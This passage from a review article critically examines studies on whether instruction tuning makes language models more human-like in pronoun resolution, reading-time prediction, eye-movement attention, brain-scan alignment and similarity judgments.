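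Comparing models of nearly the same size doesn't show a consistent effect of dialogue training either. DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on online conversations, comes in three sizes close to those of GPT-2. At the smallest size, DialoGPT failed Discourse Attraction and GPT-2 passed. At the two larger sizes, DialoGPT passed and GPT-2 failed. But the largest DialoGPT failed the other test, which the GPT-2 of similar size passed.

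The evidence on instruction tuning comes from six matched pairs of base and tuned models. In all four Llama pairs, the two models had identical results. After tuning, one of the two Mistral models lost Discourse Attraction and the other gained the strong version of Standard Attraction. Kim and Davis suggest that instruction tuning rewards concise, relevant answers, while human conversation includes digressions. That may be true, but one loss and one gain are too few changes to need an explanation.

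Pass/fail scores are also crude. A small change in $\Delta$ can change a model's result, while a large change that doesn't cross the threshold goes unrecorded. A model passes Grammatical Asymmetry only if it shows no effect, so a precise measurement can make it fail because of a difference too small to detect in people's reading times. Reporting $\Delta$ for each pair, with its confidence interval, would show much more about tuning than the table of passes does.

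### Producing and interpreting pronouns

The other pronoun studies in this section either tested only tuned models or didn't compare any tuned model with its own base model. They describe how assistants behave but can't show what tuning changed.

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, studied a difference between two similar tasks. When people continue "John infuriated Bill", they choose whom to mention. When they continue "John infuriated Bill. He", they first have to decide who "he" is. People choose the subject more often in the second task, because writers tend to use pronouns for subjects and readers take this into account. By Bayes' rule,

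$$P(\text{subject} \mid \text{he}) = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{subject})\,P(\text{subject})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{subject})\,P(\text{subject}) + P(\text{he} \mid \text{object})\,P(\text{object})}.$$

Suppose the next person mentioned is the subject 40% of the time and the object 60% of the time, and writers use "he" for 80% of references to the subject and 30% of references to the object. Then "he" refers to the subject in 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 64% of cases.

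Since both characters are men, the probability of the word "he" can't show which one a model links it to. The researchers therefore used four kinds of prompts, which asked the model to choose a person, continue the text, or answer Yes or No about the subject. The Yes or No question counted as two kinds because it was scored both by the answer and by the probability of "Yes". They tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The human asymmetry appeared in six of the sixteen combinations of model and prompt, and never in Qwen. Llama 70B answering Yes or No was the closest match. The figures are differences in percentage points.

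| | People | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the verb on whom to mention | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Effect of the verb on who "he" is | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| Extra subject choices with "he", verbs like "infuriate" | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Extra subject choices with "he", verbs like "praise" | 35.2 | 31.0 |

Llama nearly matched the asymmetry, but the verb had less than half the effect it has on people. The match is also uncertain because the Yes/No questions were always about the subject. If a model outputs "Yes" more readily for a question about a pronoun than for one about the next sentence, it will appear to have the human asymmetry even if it has not learned how writers use pronouns. Asking about the object in half the questions would separate the two explanations.

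Lam and colleagues found that asking the models to continue the text gave the least human-like results, though this was the task people had done. With this prompt, the 8B Llama reversed the effect of the verb when choosing whom to mention. This seems to conflict with the strong biases that Kankowski and colleagues found in continuations, but their first experiment supplied "because" or "and so", while Lam and colleagues supplied no connective. Without one, a model may follow "John infuriated Bill" with what Bill did next. It will then mention Bill, which looks like a reversed bias but is a sensible way to describe a result. Coding the coherence relation of each continuation would show how much of the conflict comes from continuations like this.

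The researchers tried base models, but these couldn't follow the instructions reliably. A comparison is still possible, because a base model needs no instruction to continue "John infuriated Bill. He". People could judge from the continuation whether "He" refers to John or Bill.

An earlier study by the same group, *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), shows another way a bias can be too strong. The study repeated experiments showing that after people read many stories where the pronoun always refers to the subject, they are more likely to read an ambiguous pronoun that way too. A version of InstructGPT with the earlier stories in its prompt adapted in the same way in stories like "Ada talked with Eva. She…".

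InstructGPT did not adapt to patterns based on meaning. In "Ada sent a letter to Eva", Ada is the source of the letter and Eva the goal, and people somewhat prefer to interpret a later "she" as the goal. When asked whether the pronoun referred to the goal, InstructGPT always said yes, whether the earlier stories had favoured sources or goals, while people's answers shifted with the stories. The second model, Google's FLAN-UL2, answered "Yes" to every question about an ambiguous pronoun, whichever person the question named, so its answers contained no information about reference.

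The study simulated up to 60 participants by running the model at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). Because every simulated participant was the same tuned model, the extreme goal bias could have come from pretraining or from tuning.

### When a pronoun is ambiguous

People are sometimes unsure whom a pronoun refers to. *AMBICOREF* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) uses pairs of sentences to compare how people and coreference systems handle this ambiguity. In "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", most readers take "she" to be Emily, but in "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian" it could be either woman. People were much less certain about the second kind of sentence, while four of five older systems built specifically for coreference hardly changed their answers.

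Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORRECT-DETECT*, gave 1,930 of these sentences to GPT-4o and the tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The models chose from the same five answers as people, ranging from "definitely" one person through "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely" the other. The researchers counted how often three answers to a sentence matched. For people, the rate fell from 21.6% on clear sentences to 9.4% on ambiguous ones, a drop of 12.2 points. It fell by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 2.1 for Llama.

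This is the basis for the finding that people's answers shift about four times as much as models' do, though for Llama the ratio is closer to six. But the human figure measures agreement among three people, while the model figure measures agreement among three runs of one model. A single person asked three times might also be quite consistent about an ambiguous sentence. The share of "mostly ambiguous" answers would be a fairer comparison. It rose sharply in people, slightly in GPT-4o and hardly at all in Llama, so the difference in sensitivity is real even if the ratio isn't reliable.

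Shore and colleagues also varied the prompt. The table shows the percentage of clear sentences each model got right and the percentage of ambiguous sentences it recognised as ambiguous.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: right | Recognised | Llama: right | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.7 | 22.9 | 90.3 | 3.7 |
| Say "Ambiguous" if the question is ambiguous | 41.9 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 5.5 |
| Stop and consider if there is enough context | 37.3 | 89.7 | 61.5 | 44.4 |
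| Wait: can the context resolve the ambiguity? | 5.2 | 99.6 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 17.1 | 93.3 | 42.9 | 75.2 |

Most of the variation comes from how readily a model says "ambiguous". If a model gave this answer to a fixed share of sentences regardless of their content, its two percentages would add up to at most 100, so a higher total is evidence that it can tell the two kinds of sentence apart. GPT-4o's highest total was 127 and Llama's was 118. On the "wait" prompt, GPT-4o recognised almost every ambiguous sentence, but its total was only 105 because it called nearly everything ambiguous. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 121, no better than GPT-4o.

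People appear to do much better, getting 76.8% of the clear sentences right and recognising 78.5% of the ambiguous ones, but the scoring favours them. An answer such as "probably Emily" counted as right for a clear sentence and as recognising the ambiguity for an ambiguous one. Someone who always said "probably" and chose the right person in the clear sentences would therefore score 100% on both. The models couldn't hedge this way because they had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous".

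Shore and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident guesses over admitting uncertainty. If so, preference optimisation may be partly responsible. Testing that would require the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which is publicly available.

Any such comparison should use male and female names equally often. Among clear sentences, the tuned Llama chose the intended answer for 47.9% of those about men and 29.3% of those about women. People did so for 52.9% and 49.1%. If tuning changed how a model treats female names, that could look like a change in how it resolves coreference when the test is unbalanced.

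### Why Winograd accuracy is a poor stand-in

The best-known pronoun test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues published in 2012. Its sentences come in pairs, such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Changing the verb changes who "he" refers to, and the reader needs some knowledge of the world to see why. Language models now do so well on the test that some of its creators regard it as solved.

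A high score doesn't guarantee equal success with pronouns in ordinary text. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested the assumption that it does. If $U(\theta, C)$ is the accuracy of system $\theta$ on a challenge set $C$, and $D$ is a set of ordinary examples, the assumption is that

$$U(\theta, C) > U(\phi, C) \;\Rightarrow\; U(\theta, D) > U(\phi, D)$$

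for any other system $\phi$. They compared the tuned Llama 3.1 70B, with 32 solved examples in its prompt, with Maverick, a much smaller system trained specifically for coreference. On the original Winograd sentences, Llama scored 82% and Maverick 71%. On OntoGUM, a collection of ordinary texts that includes web forums and video blogs, Llama scored 84% and Maverick 90%. The order also reversed on English exam texts, where Llama scored 88% and Maverick 94%.

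Part of the reason may be the way people write Winograd sentences. The right answer is always the name that fits best in place of the pronoun, as in "Jim yelled at Kevin because Jim was so upset". Judging which word fits best is close to what a language model learns in pretraining. Coreference in ordinary text doesn't always follow this rule. Leakage could also raise Winograd scores, since up to 30% of the test items may be in models' training text, but the same pattern appeared on datasets with little sign of leakage.

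Winograd scores are even less suitable for measuring human-likeness. Each sentence has one right answer, so a model gets full marks for choosing it every time, even where a fifth of people would choose differently. Favouring the right answer more strongly than people do can only raise the model's score, but in a continuation task it would count as a departure from the human pattern.

The Winograd test is also a risky way to measure the effects of tuning, because instruction data can include coreference problems and a tuned model may have practised the format. Porada and Cheung trained a base Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of Winograd-like problems and found an even sharper contrast between its results on such problems and on ordinary text. A rise in Winograd accuracy after tuning could therefore come from similar practice, without the model getting better at following pronouns elsewhere.

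The wording of the question also affects accuracy. In Shore and colleagues' tests, Llama was correct on 90.3% of the clear sentences when asked a natural question such as "Who was sad?". When asked who the pronoun referred to, as in Winograd tests, its accuracy fell to 39.5%. The model often took this as a request to identify someone famous.

Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, shows that even with ordinary text, the standard datasets define coreference in different ways and can rank the same models differently. Researchers should therefore compare a base model with its tuned version on more than one of these datasets. A change that appears under only one definition may be due more to that definition than to a difference in how well the models identify which expressions refer to the same thing.

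## Comparing models with human reading and brain activity

Tests of grammar and coreference compare a model with people at chosen points, such as one verb or one pronoun. With recordings of people reading, researchers can compare the two at every word of an ordinary text, without asking the model any questions. Three studies from 2023 used such recordings to study the effects of tuning, and their main results seem to conflict. Tuned models predicted reading times worse than base models of equal quality, and their attention resembled human eye movements slightly less, but their internal states resembled human brain activity more.

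### From surprisal to reading times

People slow down at words they don't expect. Surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, holds that the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. To test a model, researchers measure how well the surprisal it assigns to each word predicts the time people spend reading that word. They measure reading time with self-paced reading, where people press a button to reveal each word, or with eye-tracking, where a camera records how long people's eyes rest on each word.

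Long and rare words take more time in any context, and they also tend to have high surprisal, so a simple correlation proves little. Researchers therefore fit a regression that includes length and frequency:

$$\mathrm{RT}_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{2}\big(a_k\, s_{t-k} + b_k\,\mathrm{length}_{t-k} + c_k\,\mathrm{freq}_{t-k}\big) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\mathrm{RT}_t$ is the reading time of word $t$ and $s_t$ is its surprisal. The two previous words are included because a difficult word often slows the reader on the words after it. The researchers then fit the regression again without surprisal and calculate the average gain in log-likelihood per word:

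$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\log p_{\text{with}}(\mathrm{RT}_t) - \log p_{\text{without}}(\mathrm{RT}_t)\big].$$

A gain of 0.01 means that surprisal removes about 2% of the variance that length and frequency leave unexplained.

The details vary between studies, so their scores aren't comparable. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, remove only the current word's surprisal for the second regression. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, remove all three surprisal terms. They also measure the gain on held-out data, because adding a predictor can never lower the likelihood of the data used for fitting. Both studies average reading times over readers. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) uses a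 stricter regression that lets every effect differ between readers.

In English, bigger and better language models have usually predicted reading times worse. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler's 2023 explanation, as summarised in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), is that larger models predict rare words well, so they assign low surprisal to words that still slow people down. But on OneStop, a large English eye-tracking collection from 2025, Kajikawa and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium did better than GPT-2 Small. In a study of Chinese, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), surprisal's predictive power for one eye-tracking measure rose with each increase in model size from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

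### Tuned models and reading times

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 26 models, seven of them tuned, on the Dundee Corpus (eye movements over newspaper articles) and the Natural Stories Corpus (self-paced reading). The table shows the gain from surprisal before and after tuning. Higher values are better, and they appear to be in thousandths.

| Pair | Newspaper articles | Stories |
|---|---|---|
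| Llama-2 7B | 10.3 → 9.0 | 6.4 → 7.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 9.4 → 9.1 | 5.4 → 5.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.2 → 8.7 | 4.5 → 5.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.1 → 11.2 | 7.6 → 8.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.5 → 9.1 | 5.4 → 5.5 |

Tuning improved the fit in eight of these ten comparisons. The other two tuned models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, did worse than a GPT-3 base model on both corpora, but it isn't clear that OpenAI built them from that base. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the direct effect of tuning is inconsistent. They suggest that RLHF may do more harm than supervised tuning, since Llama-2 had RLHF and Falcon did not. But this compares only one family of each kind, so any other difference between Llama-2 and Falcon could explain the contrast equally well.

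Their main negative finding is that tuned models generally fit reading times worse than base models of equal perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a model with a perplexity of 64 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words. Tuning raised perplexity in every Llama-2 and Falcon pair. Among base models, higher perplexity went with a better fit to reading times, so one might expect the tuned models to fit much better than they did. On the stories, for example, tuned Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 64 and a score of 7.1, while OPT 2.7B, a base model from Meta with the same perplexity, scored 11.7. Kuribayashi and colleagues drew a line through the base models' results for each corpus and measure, and the tuned models fell below it in 32 of 34 cases. They calculated a *p*-value below one in ten million by treating the 34 cases as independent,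 although the cases come from seven models in three families.

Equal perplexity is also a questionable standard. Suppose that at every word of a story, a model gives 29% of its probability to starting a reply or some other unsuitable continuation. This adds half a bit to the surprisal of every word. The perplexity of the base Llama-2 7B would then rise from 45 to 64, but its fit would stay at 6.4, because the regression absorbs a constant into $\beta_0$. Compared with OPT 2.7B, it would seem to have lost predictive power, though it would predict the differences between words just as well. The 32 cases therefore show that tuning raises perplexity without the better fit that accompanies high perplexity in small base models, but they don't show that a tuned model predicts reading worse than its own base.

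### Entropy and prompting

There is better evidence of harm when entropy replaces surprisal in the regression. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal a model expects at the next position, before it sees the word. Rényi entropy generalises it. With the setting that Kuribayashi and colleagues used, it equals

$$H_{0.5} = 2\log_2 \sum_w \sqrt{p(w)},$$

which gives unlikely words more weight. Both measures depend on the whole distribution over next words, whereas surprisal depends only on the word that occurs. In the Llama-2 and Falcon pairs, tuning lowered the fit in 13 of 20 comparisons based on entropy. One possible cause is sharpening, which would change the probabilities of many unlikely words at once, but the study didn't test this.

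Kuribayashi and colleagues also tried to improve the tuned models with nine prompts. In one, they asked the model to complete the sentence as simply as possible. In another, they explained that the aim was to reproduce human reading times and that people make noisy predictions. The table averages the three Llama-2 sizes and shows the highest score with any of the nine prompts.

| Measure and text | Base | Tuned | Tuned, best prompt |
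|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, newspaper | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Surprisal, stories | 5.5 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Shannon entropy, newspaper | 7.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Shannon entropy, stories | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Rényi entropy, newspaper | 12.6 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Rényi entropy, stories | 8.7 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

With surprisal, no prompt helped Llama-2. With entropy, the best prompts recovered about two-thirds of the loss in one case and more than all of it in the other three. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of nine prompts, chosen on the test data. The base models were tested without prompts, and a few words of context might have improved them too. Prompts asking for simple grammar or vocabulary generally worked better than those asking for complex language, perhaps because tuned models predict more elaborate sentences than readers expect.

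None of this made the tuned models perform as well as small base models. GPT-2 Small scored 15.6 and 18.2 on Rényi entropy without a prompt. Asking tuned models directly about reading difficulty worked even less well. When Kuribayashi and colleagues gave them three solved examples and asked them to rank the words of a sentence by reading difficulty, the rankings' correlations with reading times ranged from −0.04 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for surprisal from the same models.

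All these results come from isolated sentences, which may hide some effects of tuning. Kajikawa and colleagues found that GPT-2's surprisal fitted reading times best with about 500 to 1,000 tokens of preceding text. When they replaced repeated mentions of people and things in that text with pronouns, surprisal lost roughly 20% to 40% of its predictive power. Much of the benefit of a long context therefore seems to come from keeping track of who and what the text is about. Kankowski and colleagues' results suggest tuning changes how models connect clauses, so a comparison using whole stories might produce different results.

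### Attention and eye movements

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, compared models' attention with readers' eye movements. Each attention head in a model gives the current word and every earlier word a weight, which sets how much information the head takes from that word. Readers' eyes also jump back to earlier words. The study used recordings of 52 native and 56 non-native English speakers reading five science articles, one sentence at a time. For every sentence, the researchers counted each reader's jumps (saccades) from one word to another, then fitted a regression to predict the backward jumps from the attention weights of all the heads in a layer.

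The resulting score, $R^2_{\text{model}}$, is the share of the variation in jumps that attention in the model's best layer explains, averaged over readers. Because readers differ a lot, the researchers divided this score by $R^2_{\text{inter}}$, the share of the variation in individual readers' jumps that the group average explains. The table gives this ratio in per cent. Alpaca is LLaMA after training on 52,000 instructions with answers that a GPT-3 model wrote, and Vicuna is LLaMA after training on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT.

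| Model | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 53.0 | 62.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 52.5 | 61.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.9 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Alpaca 13B | 55.1 | 63.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 54.3 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 64.1 | 70.1 |

Tuning lowered every score, by 0.5 to 2.9 points, though one entry is uncertain because another table in the paper gives Alpaca 13B 64.5 for non-native readers, which would be a slight gain. Gao and colleagues call the loss small but widespread, but their layer-by-layer results show a widespread loss only at 13 billion parameters. For native readers, Alpaca 13B was significantly less human-like than LLaMA in 16 layers and significantly more human-like in four. Alpaca 7B was worse in four layers and better in three, and Vicuna 7B was worse in eight and better in nine.

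The gain from increasing model size from 7 to 65 billion parameters looks much larger, at 11 points for native readers. Part of it may come from the method, because LLaMA 65B has 64 heads in each layer and LLaMA 7B has 32, which gives the larger model's regression twice as many predictors. The larger model also has more layers to choose the best from. Comparisons between tuned and base models avoid this problem because both models in a pair have the same number of heads and layers.

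A high score means that some weighted combination of a layer's attention heads resembles where people look back. It doesn't mean that the same words are difficult for the model, or that it understands the sentence in the same way. A model can access earlier words only through attention, whereas a reader who remembers the start of a sentence doesn't need to look at it again. People also look back for reasons unrelated to language, such as their eyes landing in the wrong place.

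The models also explain little of the variation in eye movements. A group's average explained about 16% of the variation in an individual native reader's jumps, so LLaMA 7B's score of 53% corresponds to about 8%. Three fixed patterns that don't depend on the text's meaning (looking at the first word, the previous word or the current word) explained nearly 5% alone. On the same scale, Vicuna 13B's loss of 1.4 points is about 0.2% of the variation. The loss may be a real change in attention, but it is weak evidence that tuning damages what Gao and colleagues call language perception.

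### Hidden states and brain activity

In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues compared models' hidden states, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each word, with brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons. One of their three datasets shows how the method works:

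1. Take scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, with a new word every half second and an image of the brain every two seconds.
2. Give the chapter to a model and record the hidden states in one layer. Compress each to 10 numbers, and average these over the words shown during each image.
3. For each image, combine the numbers from the four images before it, because the blood response peaks about six seconds after a word.
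4. Fit a regression that predicts the activity of each small region in the brain's language areas from those 40 numbers, using three-quarters of the data.
5. Predict the remaining quarter, and correlate the predictions with the recorded activity.

The researchers repeated this for every layer and kept the highest correlation, which they call brain alignment. Tuning raised it by an average of 6.2% across the three datasets, a relative gain that would take a correlation of 0.200 to 0.212.

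The 17 tuned models in that average come from only eight base models, and five of the 17 share the same one. The results are less uniform when grouped by base model.

| Base model | Tuned versions | Alignment before tuning | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Small | 1 | 0.135 | +13% |
| T5 Base | 2 | 0.162 | 0% |
| T5 Large | 2 | 0.141 | +21% |
| T5 XL | 5 | 0.183 | +8% |
| T5 XXL | 2 | 0.246 | −3% |
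| LLaMA 7B | 2 | 0.226 | +1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 2 | 0.220 | +3% |
| LLaMA 33B | 1 | 0.227 | +2% |

The median change in alignment is just under 3%. The large gains all come from T5, a family of Google models that learned mainly by filling gaps in text instead of predicting the next word, so those gains may not carry over to current assistants. The researchers also tested four sizes of GPT-2, and tuning lowered alignment in all four by 1% to 4%. They left the GPT-2 models out of the main average because these scored near chance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Including them lowers the median to below 1%.

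Aw and colleagues suggest that the larger models improved little because they were already near the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score given the noise in the scans. The average ceiling was 0.224, and three of the larger base models were at or above it. But on one dataset, LLaMA 7B scored 0.405 against a ceiling of 0.359, which suggests that the estimates are too low and makes their explanation uncertain.

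To test whether the instructions themselves mattered, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca data twice, once with the instructions and once without them. For example, the second version might omit the request to write a paragraph on a given topic but keep the topic and the paragraph. Alignment rose during both kinds of training and ended higher with the instructions. The researchers conclude that the extra text and the instructions both contributed. This is good evidence that some of the gain did not depend on the instructions. The size of the instructions' effect is less certain, because the comparison used one base model and one dataset, and because the control model probably also learned to follow instructions to some extent, as Hewitt and colleagues' response-tuned models did.

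The study links the gain to knowledge of the world. Among the tuned models, brain alignment correlated at 0.81 with scores on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and at 0.95 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models contain more knowledge, so these correlations can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of size.

### Newer evidence on brain alignment

Aw and colleagues added four newer matched pairs, from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-2, and measured their alignment with brain activity in three ways. With the regression method, alignment rose in two pairs, fell in one and stayed the same in one. With CKA, which compares the overall structure of two sets of data, it rose in all four. With RSA, which checks whether texts that the model represents similarly also produce similar brain activity, it rose in both Gemma pairs and fell in both Llama-2 pairs. They report that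 the trend holds across measures, but it is clear only with CKA.

In *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared five matched pairs of untuned and tuned models against brain scans of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. On average, the tuned models correlated more strongly with brain activity. The researchers call the difference statistically significant in the introduction and conclusion, but report only "a trend toward significance" in the results section. With only five pairs, neither result would be strong evidence.

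*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) also reports better alignment after tuning, in two models that process video as well as text. The base and tuned versions of each model received the same instruction, "Describe the video", but the base versions had less training on such requests, so the gain may come partly from the prompt.

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reviews the conflicting results and cites work from 2025 in which Alpaca and Vicuna predicted brain activity during reading no better than LLaMA did. Aw and colleagues tested these models too, and both groups used fMRI, so different human measures can't explain the disagreement. The effects in the LLaMA models were only 1% to 4%, so differences in the texts, the brain regions or the fitting method could be enough to hide a gain or create one.

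### The same models under three readouts

The three original studies measured different parts of a model. Kuribayashi and colleagues used its output probabilities, Gao and colleagues its attention weights, and Aw and colleagues mainly its hidden states. Tuning could easily change one without changing the others in the same way. Aw and colleagues also tested surprisal against reading times from the Natural Stories Corpus, using a plain correlation that did not correct for word length or frequency. Their results can be compared with those of Gao and colleagues for three tuned versions of LLaMA, although the two groups may have used different releases of Vicuna. The table gives the change from the base model as a percentage of the base model's score.

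| Tuned model | Attention and eye movements (native readers) | Hidden states and brain activity | Surprisal and reading times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | −1.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | −2.1 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | −2.5 | +4.1 | 0.0 |

All the changes are small, and none of these models became consistently more or less human-like. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing headline results from different measures. On reading times, the studies agree fairly well. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that tuning improved the fit of surprisal on the same stories in all five Llama-2 and Falcon pairs. Aw and colleagues found a large loss only in some T5 models. For example, the correlation fell from 0.303 in T5 Large to 0.145 in its Flan version, but only to 0.291 in a version with additional training on the Alpaca data.

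The effect of model size supports the same explanation. Larger models had more human-like attention and hidden states, but their surprisal usually predicted English reading times worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* finds that surprisal from larger models also predicts brain scans worse, so the kind of human data doesn't explain this difference. Hidden states can also predict reading times better than surprisal. In *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), the early layers of two base models better predicted how long people first looked at a word, while surprisal better predicted the total time they spent on it.

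The reading-time comparison needs repeating on newer models. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested reading times on matched pairs of base and tuned models from the last two years. Recent work on reading, including that of Kajikawa and colleagues, still relies mainly on GPT-2. The original finding used only tuned models from 2022 and 2023, so it is unknown whether it holds for the assistants of 2026, which receive much more post-training. A new study could also calculate surprisal from every layer of a model, as *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) does. If tuning changed the fit only in the last layers, earlier layers would still contain the information that predicts human reading.

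### Training a model on reading times

Further training can also improve the fit, if that is its goal. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, trained three sizes of GPT-2 on eye-tracking data. Their reward is

$$r(\theta) = -\min_{\beta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathrm{RT}_n - \beta^{\top}x_\theta(n)\big)^2,$$

where $x_\theta(n)$ contains the surprisal of word $n$ under the model, together with its length and frequency. For each batch of words, the method finds the coefficients $\beta$ that predict the reading times best, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the remaining error smaller. The model thus learns to produce more useful surprisal values without ever writing an answer. The researchers could also add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in RLHF.

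They used three collections of eye-tracking data and tested each trained model on all three. The gain in log-likelihood from surprisal rose in every combination except when models trained on either of the two larger collections were tested on the smallest. At its best point during training, the gain was 16% to 81% above its starting value when the training and test words came from the same collection, and 2% to 37% above when they came from different ones. These figures are probably too high, because the best point was chosen using the test data, and the smallest increases may be due to chance. Still, the improvements on collections the models weren't trained on suggest that they learned more than the habits of one group of readers.

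The training made the models worse in other ways, raising perplexity and slightly lowering accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark. A stronger penalty reduced the damage but also the gain. Instruction tuning also raised perplexity in the Llama-2 and Falcon models, but its effect on the fit was mixed. The fit mostly improved for surprisal and mostly worsened for entropy. The effect on fit seems to depend on what the training rewards. Kiegeland and colleagues worked only with base models, so they did not test whether an assistant could learn to predict human reading times and still follow instructions well.

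## Comparing models with human judgments and choices

Reading times and brain scans measure responses that people barely control. Most psychology experiments ask people to make decisions, such as which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, or whether to take a sure $3,000 over a gamble. The largest study of such decisions, from May 2026, found that post-training makes models worse at predicting them, while several smaller studies found that it makes them better. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies score models, because post-training can make a model match the majority's answer more often but predict the full range of answers less well.

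### Similarity judgments

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models to rate how similar two sensations are from written descriptions. A colour, for example, appeared only as a code such as #FF0000. Each prompt described the task, gave three example pairs with human ratings, and ended with a new pair. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

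| Sensation | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For pitch and consonants, the researchers split the human raters into two halves and compared their ratings. The halves correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as another group of people. GPT-4's ratings also reproduced the known tendency of Western listeners to hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar.

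These results don't isolate the effect of tuning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are chat models and GPT-3 is an older text-completion model, but they also differ in size and training data, and the study didn't compare tuned and untuned versions of the same model. Averaging ten ratings also hides how much a model's answers vary.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) did test matched pairs. It used 2,539 word triplets for which at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. A model's choice was the word whose hidden state was closer to that of the third word. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which the choice from each model's best layer matched the human majority, averaged over the pairs in each model family.

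| Family | Pairs | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron | 1 | 59.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 66.5 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| OpenELM | 4 | 79.8 | 79.3 |

Agreement rose in 10 of the 14 pairs, but nearly all of the total gain came from the five Minitron and Qwen pairs, whose base models started far below the rest. The other nine pairs gained an average of one point. The researchers gave the base models each word alone and the tuned models the same word inside a chat template. Models often process the first token of an input unusually, and a template puts other tokens before the word, so some of the large gains may come from the format. Giving the base models a few neutral words before each test word would show how much of the gain the format explains.

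The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, about as often as the better models did. A model that always picked the majority's answer would score 100%, but no person behaves like that. Linhardt and colleagues also checked whether a model's two candidate words were almost equally close on triplets where people disagreed, and the correlation was below 0.4 for every model. For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", while every base model chose "rat".

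### Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predict each person's answers. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, items and answers. In one experiment, people press E if a string such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" is an English word and R if it isn't.

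The model reads the transcript, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each answer $r_i$ given everything before it. The score is the average negative log-likelihood,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(r_i \mid \text{transcript before } r_i),$$

where lower is better. The best model of all was a base model, Qwen2.5 72B, at 1.557. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the answer a person gave.

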